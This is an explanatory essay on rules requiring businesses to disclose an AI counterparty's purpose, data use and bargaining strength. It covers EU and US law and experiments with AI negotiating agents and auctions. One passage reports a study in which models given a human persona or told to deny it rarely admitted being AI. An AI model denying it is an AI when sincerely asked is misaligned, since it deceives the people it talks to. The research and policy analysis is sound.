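# Telling people what an AI counterparty can do, not only that it is an AI

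## Announcing an AI and describing what it can do

Most AI disclosure rules now in force require a business to tell people only that they are dealing with an AI. A smaller group of proposals would also require it to disclose what the system is trying to achieve, what it knows or can infer about the person, and how well it persuades or bargains. These facts matter most when the AI is a counterparty, meaning the party on the other side of a deal, a conversation or a piece of advice, whose interests may differ from the person's own.

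Suppose a buyer opens the chat window on a car dealer's website and offers €12,800 for a hatchback listed at €14,900. An AI system answers for the dealer, praises the car's service history and lowers the price to €14,600. The buyer mentions that she starts a new job on Monday and needs a car by then. The system offers €14,000 if she signs today, and she signs. Suppose also that she would have paid up to €14,500 and the dealer would have accepted as little as €13,000. The deal then produced a total gain of €1,500, of which the dealer got €1,000 and the buyer €500. The dealer's surplus share, meaning its fraction of the total gain, was two thirds.

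At a minimum, the dealer could have given her a presence disclosure before she started typing, which states only that an AI is involved, such as "You are interacting with an AI system." She would learn that no salesman is at the keyboard, which is useful because she would know not to count on the seller getting tired. But she would learn nothing about the price, and she may wrongly conclude, for instance, that a computer must be quoting a fixed one.

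A purpose disclosure states what people have instructed or trained the system to achieve, and for whom. Here it might read, "This system works for the dealer, who has told it to get the highest price you will accept and to close the sale today." The buyer can then see that the deadline and the kind words about the service history are both part of the sales plan.

A profile disclosure states what information a system has or infers about a person and how it uses that information. The dealer's system might have a record of the buyer's eleven visits to the same listing, an estimate of her income based on her postcode, and her remark about Monday, and use all three to set how slowly it lowers the price. If she had known this, she would not have mentioned Monday.

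She can't judge from any of this how large the system's effect is. She needs a performance disclosure, a statement of measured results such as "Buyers who negotiate with this system pay on average €400 more than buyers of similar cars who negotiate with our staff." She can then decide whether a trip to the showroom is worth an afternoon. For a system that argues instead of selling, the corresponding figure would be its persuasion effect, which is how much an exchange changes people's attitudes or choices, measured against a comparison group or their own earlier answers.

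Purpose, profile and performance disclosures are all capability disclosures, statements of what the AI aims at, knows or can do. Whether any of them is worth requiring depends on three tests:

1. Is the statement true, and can somebody measure whether it is?
2. Do people understand it? Comprehension means only that they can correctly say what the disclosure told them.
3. Does it leave them better off?

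A disclosure that passes one test may fail the next. The buyer may read the €400 figure correctly, repeat it a week later, and still have paid €14,000 because she needed the car. She may even do worse than she would have without the disclosure, if the dealer's candor in printing the figure makes her trust the dealer. The first test can also be hard to apply. Anyone can check a presence disclosure. An inspector could compare a purpose disclosure with the dealer's written instructions, but a system may also bargain hard because its training rewarded hard bargaining, and the inspector could not see this in the instructions. To check the €400 figure, someone has to decide which cars and which buyers count as similar.

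### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires little more than a notice that people are dealing with an AI. Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, puts this duty on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system on others, has no duty under Article 50(1). A dealer who rents a chatbot from a software company can therefore normally leave the notice to that company. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also treats a dealer as a provider if the dealer modifies an existing system and runs it under the dealership's own name. The guidelines, which date from July 2026, are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act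 with authority. Fines for breaching the duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized firm.

The provider must design the system so that people learn clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI. The European Commission describes the content of the notice as the "artificial, non-human nature of the interacting counterpart", and the sentence in the car buyer's first notice is the Commission's sample wording. The Commission accepts a spoken sentence on the telephone, but a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, the bare word "assistant", or a general banner about a website's use of AI is not enough on its own.

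The European Commission's list of inadequate notices also includes "technical or capability-based descriptions", but this does not count against telling users what an AI can do. The Commission's example is a notice that the system uses LLMs (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots), which is inadequate because it names the technology without explaining the system's function, its implications for the user or its artificial origin. This objection probably does not create a duty to explain function and implications, because the passage on what a notice must contain mentions only the artificial origin.

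AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, get stricter treatment. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The European Commission's justification is that people need to know who delegated the authority and who is responsible for the consequences. This reveals only part of the agent's purpose, because the car buyer would learn that the system acts for the dealer but not what the dealer had told it to do. Even so, that would matter if she had met the system on a marketplace site and taken it for a neutral helper.

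Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction with an AI, so much of AI's influence on a sale falls outside the duty. If a human salesman reads out lines that an AI suggests on his screen, the buyer is talking to the salesman, and nobody has to mention the AI. The European Commission also excludes recommender systems and back-end tools that support decisions without conversing with anyone. A dealer could therefore use an AI to work out the lowest price worth offering each visitor, have a salesman make the offer, and owe no notice under this article.

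There is also an exception for cases where it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, the average consumer of EU consumer law, that the other party is an AI. Critics expected this exception to remove much of the rule's effect. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) reported the argument that well-known systems such as ChatGPT might be exempt because everyone knows what they are. The European Commission has since read the exception narrowly. It limits the exception to cases with almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, and excludes systems open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or others for whom it is less obvious. A customer-service chatbot on a website does not qualify, so on this reading the car buyer must be told that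 she is dealing with an AI.

The European Commission thinks it is enough in most cases to give one prominent notice that a system is an AI, but that reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier cases, such as financial, legal and health advice, and companion chatbots to which people may grow attached. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. In *Disclosure by Design*, a paper largely from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models whether they were AI in about 7,000 text and 42,000 voice test cases. The models often said they were when instructed simply to be a helpful assistant, much less often when given a human persona, and hardly ever when told to deny it. The deployer normally writes these instructions. If a deployer can stop a system from disclosing even that it is an AI, a fuller disclosure of its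 aims and methods should not depend on what the system says about itself.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to build honesty about being an AI into the model, so that it remains whatever the deployer does. Their proposal deliberately covers only whether an AI is present. It requires a straight answer to questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", but excludes questions about the role the system is playing. It doesn't cover the car buyer's more useful question, whether the system is trying to get more money out of her.

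The European Commission, drawing on the Act's recitals, says Article 50(1) aims to let people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and calibrate their trust. It is hard to see how just telling people they are dealing with an AI could help them calibrate their trust, since they also need to know the other side's goals and how good it is at achieving them. Experiments on political messages have found that an AI label barely changes how persuasive they are.

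Article 50(3) comes closer to a profile disclosure. It covers emotion recognition systems, which infer feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or a voice, and biometric categorisation systems, which use such data to sort people into groups, for instance by age. Here the deployer must tell the people exposed that the system is operating. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, gives the example of a financial company whose AI adviser studies a customer's expression and tone of voice for signs of stress. If the dealer used the same tool in a video chat, it would have to tell the buyer that a system was reading her emotions, but not what the system had inferred or why it was being used. The Act does not require deployers to disclose the reasons for the system's operation, which DLA Piper notes the Commission confirms in a separate set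 of questions and answers, though EU data protection law has its own requirements about purposes. Because the definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data, a system that inferred the buyer's anxiety from the wording of her typed messages would seem to fall outside it, although the inference could be just as accurate and just as harmful to her.

### Companion chatbots in twelve American states

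Recent legislation in the United States has come from the states and has centred on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare the twelve laws that states had passed by September 2026 in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

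All twelve require a clear and conspicuous disclosure that the user is communicating with an AI and not a human. Some states require a notice only at the outset, others require repeated or persistent notices in long conversations, and several have stricter rules for minors. Washington goes furthest, according to Tobey and colleagues, by requiring providers to prevent chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human, a rule that several other states apply only for minors. Some states also make operators publish their protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, but these disclosures describe the company's procedures, and a user in the middle of a conversation is unlikely to look for them.

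These laws do next to nothing for the car buyer. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes, and most cover only systems that present themselves as human-like and maintain a relationship over many conversations. She would be better protected in Maine. Frei and Sparzynski report that a separate law there requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable consumer might otherwise be deceived into thinking a chatbot is human. But that notice is only a presence disclosure, which tells her she is dealing with an AI and not what it can do.

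### Proposals for saying more

Frei and Sparzynski, two doctoral researchers at Bucerius Law School, argue that merely labelling companion chatbots as AI fails even when people read and believe the label. They base this on the ELIZA effect, named after a simple conversational program from 1966, in which users credit a machine with feelings and understanding even though they know it is a machine. They add that the label can backfire, since some studies find that people, especially socially anxious people, trust a chatbot more and tell it more once they know that no human is listening. That would also matter in a negotiation, where whatever the buyer reveals about her deadline or budget goes to the other side.

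Frei and Sparzynski offer North Carolina's bill SB 624 as a better model. As they described it in September 2025, the bill would require a companion chatbot to disclose, in short and accessible language, that it is not human or sentient, that it is a statistical model designed to mimic conversation, and that it does not experience emotions like love or lust or have personal preferences. Users would also give informed consent by acknowledging that they understood this. The consent requirement at least takes comprehension seriously, though clicking a button is weak evidence that a user has understood.

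The notice's content is odder. It goes beyond disclosing that an AI is present, since it covers what the system lacks, but the same words would fit every companion chatbot on the market. A user would not learn from them whether the company had trained this one to keep her talking or to sell her a subscription. The notice also does poorly on the first test, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a system is sentient, whereas there is a record of what a company told its system to do.

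Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, comes closer to addressing the car buyer's problem in its principles for AI financial products. On the product's purpose, it says companies should "clearly disclose all revenue sources from consumer interactions", along with conflicts of interest, financial incentives and any affiliate or commercial relationship that may lead the product to promote a particular investment. They should also label sponsored recommendations conspicuously. On the user's profile, it says they should tell her what data the product is using for a recommendation, in terms specific to that interaction, and how the company or third parties may profit from what she shares.

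Consumer Reports asks for less disclosure about performance. Its principles call for disclosing the limits of the product's capabilities, the tasks it is unsuited to, and some indication of confidence with each recommendation. They do not call for measured results, such as how customers who followed the advice fared compared with those who did not.

The Consumer Reports principles also address when to disclose. A company should disclose its business model and data practices when a customer opens an account, but this does not replace the disclosures it should make with each recommendation. The more a decision costs, or the harder it is to undo, the more specific the disclosure should be. Generic warnings such as "this is not investment advice" are not enough by themselves. These rules cover products that advise customers and, under the same principles, must put the customer's benefit ahead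 of revenue. A dealer's negotiating system has no such duty, so the customer would have to rely more on the disclosure.

In Europe the newest text is the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal of 11 November 2026 that would replace the Union's directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. Its one plain purpose disclosure applies to human influencers, who would have to mark each promotional communication "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Followers who see the label learn that the promotion is paid for. A similar label at the top of the chat window would help the car buyer.

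The draft Digital Fairness Act's provisions on AI deal with the consumer's side of the transaction. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article by Dolejš in the Czech trade magazine CIOtrends, describes Articles 26 and 27, which cover automated systems that conclude contracts for consumers. A trader who offers such a system would have to make the consumer choose, at first use, whether to confirm every contract, only the kinds she specifies (such as those above a maximum price), or none. The trader would also have a duty to inform, meant to keep shopping agents from becoming "double agents", which presumably means agents that appear to serve the buyer while favouring a seller. This duty is in spirit a purpose disclosure, but it concerns the buyer's own agent, which poses a different problem from a dealer's agent that openly serves the dealer.

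New York already goes further on prices, with a law that requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has set a price using a customer's personal data.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost. A presence disclosure is one sentence that a provider can write once and use for every system. A performance disclosure needs a study with a comparison group, and somebody would have to repeat it whenever the dealer changed the instructions or the provider updated the model. A small dealership cannot do that. Regulators are aware of such complaints. The European Commission's proposal includes measures to reduce burdens "without loss of consumer protection". The objection is weaker against purpose disclosures, since the dealer who wrote the instruction already knows what it says. Where hundreds of dealers rent the same system, its provider could run one study for all of them, with some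 loss of precision.

Businesses will also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A negotiating system's instructions may contain the lowest price the dealer will take, and publishing that would give the buyer the whole €1,500. Courts have already had to weigh secrecy against explanation in disputes over automated credit decisions. But this objection applies only to detailed disclosure. The dealer could disclose an instruction such as "Get the highest price the buyer will accept" without revealing anything a competitor could use. A sensible buyer would assume that a human salesman had this goal, but it is less clear that she would assume it of a chatbot with a friendly name.

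Notice fatigue is the objection with the most official support. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people stop seeing a notice that appears everywhere, and asks for disclosures that are proportionate to their context. Gausen and colleagues likewise say that labels on chat windows lose their effect as people get used to them. Longer notices on every chatbot would make this worse. One could reply, however, that people learn to ignore a notice because it never changes and never bears on what they are about to do, and that both are true of the universal AI label. A figure that differed from dealer to dealer would avoid both problems, at least at first, but whether people would keep reading it needs testing.

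The last objection is to disclosure itself. If a system manipulates people, the government should forbid it, because a notice only shifts the work of resisting onto the person least able to do it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes this complaint about the Digital Fairness Act, which she thinks still leaves too much responsibility with users. Yet much of the draft consists of prohibitions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes Article 10, which would ban online interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Article 12 would forbid advertisements that rely on profiling where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or where the trader uses sensitive categories of data. In the United States, Connecticut applies the same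 idea to capabilities. Legislators there apparently did not think it would help to describe certain harmful capabilities to minors, since Tobey and colleagues explain that a company may not offer minors a companion chatbot at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of those interactions.

A ban is surely right for the worst conduct, and disclosure was never meant to excuse it. Under the AI Act's recitals, a proper notice does not make an unlawful system lawful. But a ban has to define what it forbids, and most hard bargaining is permitted. Article 13 of the draft Digital Fairness Act shows how narrow a ban may have to be. It would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling only when they are used "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm", as quoted by EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is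 a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect any further data to find out. The woman buying the hatchback is an adult with a new job. If the dealer's system had invented a shortage of cars, the draft's blacklist of deceptive designs would probably have covered it. But the system only detected that she was in a hurry and lowered its price slowly, as a good salesman would have done, and no legislature is likely to forbid that.

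## A marketplace where stronger AI agents got better prices

The car buyer did her own bargaining, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained on both sides, and the people they represented saw the results only afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the experiment among its own staff in San Francisco in December 2025 and published it the following April. One aim was to find out whether people with a stronger model would get better deals than people with a weaker one.

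Sixty-nine employees volunteered. Claude interviewed each one for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Everyone had $100 to spend, which the company paid out later as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had earned or spent. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack, and their owners could not step in.

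The four markets ran in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People would exchange actual goods for only one market, which was all-Opus. They didn't learn which market that was, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

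### What the stronger model gained

Many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so the researchers could compare the same person's results with each model. The same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a statistically significant difference. Items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell when an Opus agent offered them, but that difference could be due to chance.

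Using the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Anthropic also estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are 12 or 13% of the average price, $20.05. They are a fifth or more of the median price, $12, but the average is a fairer comparison because the estimates are themselves averages. The average employee took part in five or six deals in the real market, so having the weaker agent would cost somebody about $14 in worse prices, plus the value of the deals it missed. The price estimates may be somewhat high, since they cover only completed deals and Opus agents may have been better at finding promising ones.

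The company illustrates this with a broken folding bicycle, about ten years old. In an all-Opus market, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle for the same owner to the same buyer, it got $38. The bicycle was no different, so the stronger agent only transferred $27 from one colleague to another. This is an extreme case, ten times the average effect for sellers.

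*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation, found a similar pattern. It had AI agents haggle over cars, houses and electronics, using real retail prices. Compared with a pair of equally strong agents, weak buyer agents paid 1 to 2% more and weak seller agents took in 7 to 14% less. The models are old by now, but some buyer agents also lost money in a way that had little to do with haggling skill. They told the seller their user's budget when asked, and then agreed to pay more than the list price.

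### What the participants noticed

People in the survey saw their results from all four markets, so they had a better chance of noticing the gap than they would in a real market. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 is even. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made for them, by about a fifth of a point out of seven, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

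Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus bundle higher and 11 their Haiku bundle. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have come up about a third of the time. The rankings are therefore weak evidence either way about whether people could tell the difference. With so few people, a real preference could easily go undetected, and the result would have been statistically significant if three of the 11 had ranked their Opus bundle higher instead. The rankings also mix price with taste, since someone may reasonably prefer the market where his agent overpaid for something he liked. The fairness ratings are better evidence that people missed the gap.

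A price of $65 for an old folding bicycle seems about as reasonable as $38, and a buyer in an ordinary market sees only one of them. This matters for disclosure because people can often do without a warning if they can learn from experience, as a diner learns that a restaurant is bad by eating there. But someone whose agent pays $2.45 too much for each item can use it for years without finding out, unless someone with data from many users tells her.

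Anthropic did not test whether telling her would do any good. Nobody in the four markets knew which model they had, so we don't know whether people would have understood the information or used it. The participants were a small group of volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap goods with colleagues. One asked his agent to make him seem "nice and not a haggler". Strangers with more at stake might check prices more carefully, but their agents might also exploit each other more, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger. Both models came from the same company, which is an important limitation.

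### Whose weakness to disclose

The company could have warned people that their own agent was weak or that the other side's agent was strong. In the case of the bicycle, "Your agent runs on our smallest model" would have helped the owner who got $38, while "The seller's agent runs on our most capable model" would have helped the buyer who paid $65.

Warning people about their own agent is easier. The company that supplies the agent knows which model it runs on and can tell its customer privately, without weakening her negotiating position. She can then pay for a better model, set a firmer minimum price or sell the bicycle herself. The information could also help people who underestimate their agent. In the experiment behind *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people could get advice from an AI or let it negotiate for them, and the instructions deliberately left out how well it performed. Participants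 did not choose in large numbers to hand over the whole negotiation, although that took the least effort. One possible explanation in the paper is that they did not know how good the AI was.

The supplier has a commercial interest in this disclosure, because "Customers with our better model pay $2.45 less per item" also advertises the better model. The claim would become less true as more people acted on it. If every buyer and seller upgraded, the buyers' savings and the sellers' extra earnings would largely cancel out, and everybody would be paying for the more expensive model. The figure would have to come with a statement of which model the other side was using.

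Only the seller or the marketplace can warn a buyer about the seller's agent, and a seller with a strong agent doesn't want to scare buyers off. The European Commission's guidelines would have an agent disclose whom it acts for, but not how well it bargains. A buyer who knew that she faced a strong agent could ask for a second quote, walk away or use a stronger agent herself. How much she should worry depends on the agent she already has. In the mixed markets, deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. These averages cover different items, so the agents can't account for the whole difference, but an Opus seller was probably a bigger problem for buyers with Haiku than for buyers with Opus.

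*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes suggestions that agents should carry credentials, so that a person's agent deals only with others of similar capability. The agent would then read the disclosure so that its owner would not have to. But someone would first need to develop a scale for comparing agents' capabilities.

### Whether bargaining strength is one number

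The obvious scale is an agent's share of the surplus, which was two thirds for the car dealer. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a house sale in which the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, which left a surplus of $10,000 to divide. At $230,000, the median price among human negotiators, each side gets half. When GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, negotiated against a copy of itself, the median price was $225,000, so the same model scored 100% as the buyer and 0% as the seller.

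One way around this is to test every model in both roles against the same set of opponents. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 models, each in 1,800 negotiations with a simulated counterpart. When a deal was possible, the average share of the surplus ranged from 19% for GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking stayed much the same with price data from Amazon, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a score. The rate of successful deals would be a poor substitute for such a score because it hardly separates the models, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals but got only 52% of the surplus. Version numbers can mislead too, since Claude Opus 4.7 got 66%, less than the model it replaced.

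In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bought stock from simulated suppliers. The choice of model affected the bargaining results about four times as much as the type of supplier did, which further supports using a single score. But a model's rank could change by as many as thirteen places from one type of supplier to another. In the auctions of *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led in the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro led when the customers were adversarial, and the two tied in a third setting.

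These tests mostly measure how a model does against opponents that the researchers designed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) instead ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and the case for a single number looks weaker there. A seller who can make a product for $30 a unit bargains with a retailer who will sell it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

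Here, a poor choice of quantity shrinks the gain to be divided, which was fixed in the house sale. If demand is likely to be around 80 units, ordering 80 produces an expected gain of about $2,160, allowing for some unsold stock, while ordering 60 produces about $1,795. A retailer earns almost the same from 60% of the smaller gain as from half of the larger one ($1,080), but the seller earns over $350 less. Sellers who made the first offer did propose about 60 units on average, midway between the two levels of demand.

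Capability mattered most for the size of the gain. The makers' flagship models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible gain, and the weakest tier achieved 91.0%. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although the instructions forbade it. The flagships never did this when bargaining against copies of themselves. Most of these failures came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. This would be the strongest case for warning people about their own agent, since an agent that signs loss-making contracts is a liability against any opponent.

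Capability was a much poorer guide to who got the gain. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, acted as the retailer against four different sellers:

| Model acting as seller | GPT-5.2's surplus share as buyer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI's flagship) | 38% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google's flagship) | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI's middle tier) | 52% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba's flagship) | 66% |

GPT-5.2 did better against Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model, than against OpenAI's second best. A label calling Qwen3-Max a strong negotiator would be roughly right when it buys but badly wrong when it sells. As a buyer, it got 91% of the gain when dealing with a copy of itself and 61% with Gemini-3-Pro, but as a seller to the other two flagships it kept only 27%.

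Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker predicts who gets the gain more reliably than the model's capability does. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. This is suggestive, but the study covered only three makers, and the results for Alibaba's own models ranged from 53% to 91%, a wider gap than the one between the makers' averages. The finding is also consistent with the bicycle example. Between two OpenAI models, the more capable one got the larger share in either role, just as Opus did against Haiku. Project Deal compared two models from the same maker, which is where a simple ranking works best. It did not test Claude agents against another maker's agents, and Liang and Xu used no Claude models.

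The strongest measured influence on how buyers and sellers divided the gain was each agent's patience, a number set in its instructions rather than a property of the model. At 0.9, a profit is worth 90% as much if the deal takes one more round, and at 0.4 it is worth only 40% as much, so an agent with the lower number has reason to settle quickly. Buyers got 40% of the gain on average when the seller was more patient (0.9 against 0.4) and 71% when the buyer was. Four factors (patience, capability tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer) together explained only 15% of the total variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. The model's maker was not one of the four factors.

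Even so, whoever deploys the agent chooses that number, so a purpose disclosure could reveal it. Not every instruction would be worth revealing. In Project Deal, some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively, and Anthropic found no reliable effect on prices after accounting for the higher asking prices these people had set. An instruction about how much delay costs seems to matter more than one about tone. For example, a buyer who knew about the car dealer's instruction to close the sale today could reasonably expect that saying "I'll think about it" would bring the price down. Liang and Xu's results do not show how much she would gain from knowing, because they always told both agents how patient the other was. Measuring that gain would require an experiment in which only some bidders are told about their opponent.

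## An auction where bidders were told what kind of opponent they faced

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran an experiment much like this. They recruited 1,395 people in the UK through Prolific, an online panel, and gave them different descriptions of their opponent. Each person then bid against that opponent in 30 rounds of an auction. Of the 1,033 pairs, 362 were two people and 671 were a person and an AI.

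The prize in each round was 100 points. Either player could raise the bidding by 5 points at any time, and the round ended when the player who was behind gave up or did nothing for ten seconds. Both players then paid their own last bid, but only the higher bidder got the prize. Suppose the bids stand at 100 and 95. If the player at 95 stops, she loses 95 points. If she bids 105 and wins the prize, she loses only 5. She therefore has a reason to keep bidding, and so does her opponent, who would now lose 100 by stopping. In 14.2% of pairs, the average price over the 30 rounds was higher than the prize.

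The stakes were low. A prize was worth 20 pence, and anyone who finished with a negative balance simply got no bonus, so a player with a balance far below zero had little to lose by continuing to bid.

### Separating the words from the machine

People told they face a strong AI may bid less because of the description or because of how the AI plays. Ferraz and Houf call the first an information effect and the second an opponent effect. An opponent effect is specific to one system, and another company's AI might have the reverse effect. An information effect comes from the wording, so it could appear with any system described the same way.

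The experiment had three kinds of opponent: another participant, an AI trained to imitate human bidders, and an AI trained on the same human bids but with more weight on decisions that had turned out well. It also used nine descriptions of the opponent, the vaguest of which was "an opponent". Of the people who faced the second AI, 55 read only "an opponent" and 55 read that it was an "AI trained to play optimally". Both groups played the same machine, so any difference between them should come from the description. The effect of the opponent itself should show up among the people who read "an opponent", since some of them faced a person and others a machine.

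Ferraz and Houf told bidders what kind of opponent they faced without lying, so they could not tell someone facing a human that the opponent was an AI. They partly got around this limit with descriptions that gave even odds of two kinds of opponent. One description said that the opponent was equally likely to be a human or an AI trained to play optimally. Of the people who read it, 54 played each other and 59 played the AI.

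A regression on all the pairs then estimated a separate effect for each opponent and each description, treating "is" and "might be" alike. The baseline was a median price of 56.2 points (each point is 1% of the prize) for people who read "an opponent" and faced a human.

| | Change in median price | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Read that the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 points | 0.021 |
| Read that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 points | 0.013 |
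| Read that it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 points | 0.93 |
| Read that it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2 points | 0.28 |
| Actually faced the imitating AI | −9.3 points | 0.016 |
| Actually faced the optimising AI | −9.3 points | 0.004 |

The plain label "an AI", which is all that most current rules require, had no detectable effect, while a description of what the AI was trained to do had about as large an effect as the machine itself. This suggests that the content of a disclosure matters, but the gap between −3.2 and −8.8 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the effects of the human and optimising descriptions differ, by 15.5 points, than that the effects of the optimising description and the plain label do.

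The study also has a weakness in how it assigned descriptions to participants. Each combination of description and possible opponents had its own session. Every session that mentioned an optimising AI ran between 19 and 22 March 2026, while the largest session with a human opponent ran first, in February. If different kinds of people took part on different dates, that could explain some of the information effect.

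The descriptions affected bidding without convincing people. After the last round, participants could earn 15 pence by correctly guessing whether they had played a human or an AI. Of those who had been told, truthfully, that their opponent was certainly human, 61.4% guessed that it was an AI. Ferraz and Houf suggest that the prospect of a human opponent makes people competitive, while the prospect of an optimal one makes pushing seem futile. But they asked about beliefs only at the end, so they don't know what people believed while bidding.

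They also draw a lesson for the AI Act's exception for obvious cases. A description may matter even when people can work out that they face a machine, because participants who faced an AI guessed so about 90% of the time and the descriptions still changed the bidding. But 67% of those who faced a human also guessed AI, which suggests that people weren't very good at telling the difference. And the exception would remove the plain notice, for which they found no effect.

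### What "trained to play optimally" left out

"Trained to play optimally" is a purpose disclosure that accurately states the objective of the training. Many bidders probably read it as a performance disclosure, a claim that the machine was hard to beat, and in that sense it was misleading. The optimising AI won 49.9% of its rounds, slightly fewer than the imitating AI, and finished its median game 85 points down, although some large gains pulled its average up to +171. A company could exaggerate its system's strength in this way without writing anything false.

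Bidders would have gained more from knowing that neither AI ever gave up when it was only one step behind. A person could therefore win a round against it only by raising her own bid while she was already ahead, which can look like a waste of 5 points against a human. The typical participant in the baseline group raised while ahead 1.2 times per round, and the optimising description lowered this by about 0.7. The description had no clear effect on how often people answered when they were behind.

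### Protection or intimidation

Lower bidding seems to protect players, since the auction tempts them to pay more than the prize is worth. It can certainly benefit the two players as a pair. If they take turns bidding and stop at 50, together they pay 95 points for a prize of 100, compared with 115 if they stop at 60.

However, with the optimising description, the share of pairs in which both sides made a profit was 4.6 percentage points lower. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval: 0.3 to 8.9), but such pairs were already rare, at 14.9% when two people played and 5.1% when one player was an AI. Two people sometimes reached an unspoken truce in which they took turns winning at low prices. A person who expects a relentless machine may not try for one. Neither the price nor the number of profitable pairs shows how much profit the person who read the description made, which would be the most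 useful thing to know.

People mostly stopped raising while they were ahead, especially at bids between 10 and 40, where winning would still have been profitable. This timing suggests that the description intimidated them. A description that helped people escape the trap should make them give up sooner once they are behind and the price is high. Ferraz and Houf treat this analysis as exploratory, and it would be worth repeating with an opponent that is actually strong.

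In professional golf, the strong opponent was real. The economist Jennifer Brown found that other golfers took 0.8 more strokes over a four-round tournament when Tiger Woods was in contention, as Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* reported. The effect was strongest among the top-ranked players, and she estimated that it earned Woods about $6 million in extra winnings. In Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), she argues that competition can help closely matched rivals but that large differences in skill reduce effort. Other economists have questioned how general the effect is. If the effect is real, knowing how good Woods was lost his rivals money, because they still had to play him and the knowledge only made them play worse.

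Whether backing off helps therefore depends on what a person can do instead. In the auction, a bidder who backs off keeps her points. In a negotiation over a car, the €100 that a buyer stops haggling over goes to the dealer. Suppose she reads that the dealer's system is a formidable bargainer. If there is no other dealer in town, she may accept €14,000 straight away because haggling seems hopeless, and the disclosure will have cost her money. If there are others and she goes to one of them, the disclosure may have saved her money, and the first dealer has lost a sale.

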